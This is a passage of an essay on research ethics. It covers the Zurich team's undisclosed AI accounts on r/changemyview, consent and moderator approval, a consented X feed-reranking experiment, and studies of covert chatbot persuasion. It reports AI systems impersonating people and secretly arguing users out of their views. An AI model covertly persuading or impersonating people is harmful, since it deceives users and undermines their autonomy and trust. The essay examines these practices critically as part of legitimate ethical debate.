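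A study that is harmless only while its participants don't know about it conflicts with the duty to debrief them. This answers the objection that the disclosure did the damage because members were content until they heard about the experiment. According to a statement quoted in *a case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the researchers wronged the forum's users, the groups whose members the accounts impersonated, and other scientists, who depend on public trust.

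Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers would seek before studying the pupils. The r/changemyview moderators do allow some research, and they gave Retraction Watch a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. They would have refused this study, but an expected refusal is a poor excuse for not asking, because it suggests that the community objects to the plan.

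However, moderators should not have an absolute veto. They are volunteers who may not speak for every member, and some might block a study of their own biases. A committee could treat a moderator's refusal as decisive for any experiment that breaks the forum's rules or deceives its members, and as one factor among several for research that only observes public posts.

Observation can also cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors reported ethical approval but retracted the paper after the online community they had studied complained. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review or a related term.

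Platforms have duties too. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks, but the other 13 stayed active. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts, waited for the moderators' complaint before banning them. The article notes that volunteers still do the work of protecting such forums.

### Hostile posts on X, with consent

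*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to Facebook's than to the one on Reddit. Jeffrey Hancock worked on both this experiment and Facebook's. The paper appeared in *Science*, and a longer early version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

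The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model, which scored each political post on eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension left the order of posts unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down in one group's feeds and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to another group's. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

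The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. The researchers equate the estimates with about three years of change in American attitudes, but they did not test whether the effects lasted beyond a day.

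The experiment also measured how the added posts affected the people who saw them. While browsing, these participants reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness on a 100-point scale than their comparison group. The final survey detected no difference in emotions. On average, then, a week with about 11 additional hostile posts a day caused mild distress that soon faded. This evidence is useful to a review board, and Facebook's word counts could not have provided it.

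Participants accepted a consent form before installing the extension. The researchers say they gave only essential information about the study's purpose. Because they worked at American universities, an ethics board would normally have reviewed the form. Participants could stop by removing the extension or opening X on a phone. However, the team paid $20 on completion, so a participant who removed the extension on the ninth day risked losing the money.

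### Whether realism requires secrecy

The Zurich researchers' argument doesn't distinguish between knowing that a study is under way and knowing what the researchers have changed. Piccardi and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study but not which part of their experience had been changed, and 74 per cent of them said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. For research on how feeds affect people, this is a good answer to the claim that a study must be secret to be realistic.

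It is a weaker answer for persuasion, because moving a post up a feed is very different from arguing with its author under a false name. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a closer test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. The consent form disclosed that participants might encounter persuasive information, but not its subject or source. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

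The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Experiments that pay people to sit through a persuasive conversation do seem to exaggerate how persuasive a chatbot is in ordinary use, in this case about tenfold. This supports half of the Zurich team's argument, but Velez and colleagues found it with people who had consented.

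The gap arose partly because basic income seldom came up. Four in ten users in the hidden persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. A laboratory study would have missed this, and so would a secret study on a debating forum, where people come to argue.

The consent form may still have made participants more guarded. Those in the hidden persuasion group were slightly more likely than the other group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Both groups had read the same form, so the chatbot's behaviour must have caused that difference, but the form could have primed everyone to look for bias. To measure the form's influence directly, researchers would need a group that had not consented, so nobody can completely disprove the claim that secrecy changes the results. Those who rely on the claim should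 at least explain why the effect of secrecy would be large enough to matter.

Researchers can also obtain consent while withholding one fact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to the study without learning whether their partner was a person or a machine. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone in the groups exposed to false claims received a correction before leaving. The first study's design, with human and AI persuaders equally free to invent personas, could have answered much of the Zurich team's question about whether AI argues better than people do.

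Consent does limit what researchers can learn, because the people who agree are unusual. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Piccardi and colleagues needed people who used X on a desktop computer, saw a fair amount of politics there and were willing to install software that read their feed. The results would miss people who distrust researchers or see X only on a phone. These gaps make it risky to generalise, but they are a separate problem from participants' awareness of the study. Paying more people to join or building a phone version would narrow them.

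Undisclosed AI accounts in a live forum are harder to study with consent, because everyone who reads a thread is exposed to them. The moderators could announce that AI will run some accounts for the next three months, and those accounts could reply only to members who had signed up. But the announcement would put members on their guard, and people who hadn't signed up would still read the replies. If the members refused, researchers would have to build their own forum, where people might behave differently.

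Piccardi and colleagues' method also can't show what would happen if X changed the ranking for everyone. Politicians and journalists might write less angrily if angry posts no longer reached readers, but they have no reason to change because of 1,256 altered feeds. Only X can test a change for everyone, and like Facebook in 2012, it could probably do so without its users' consent or a review board's approval.
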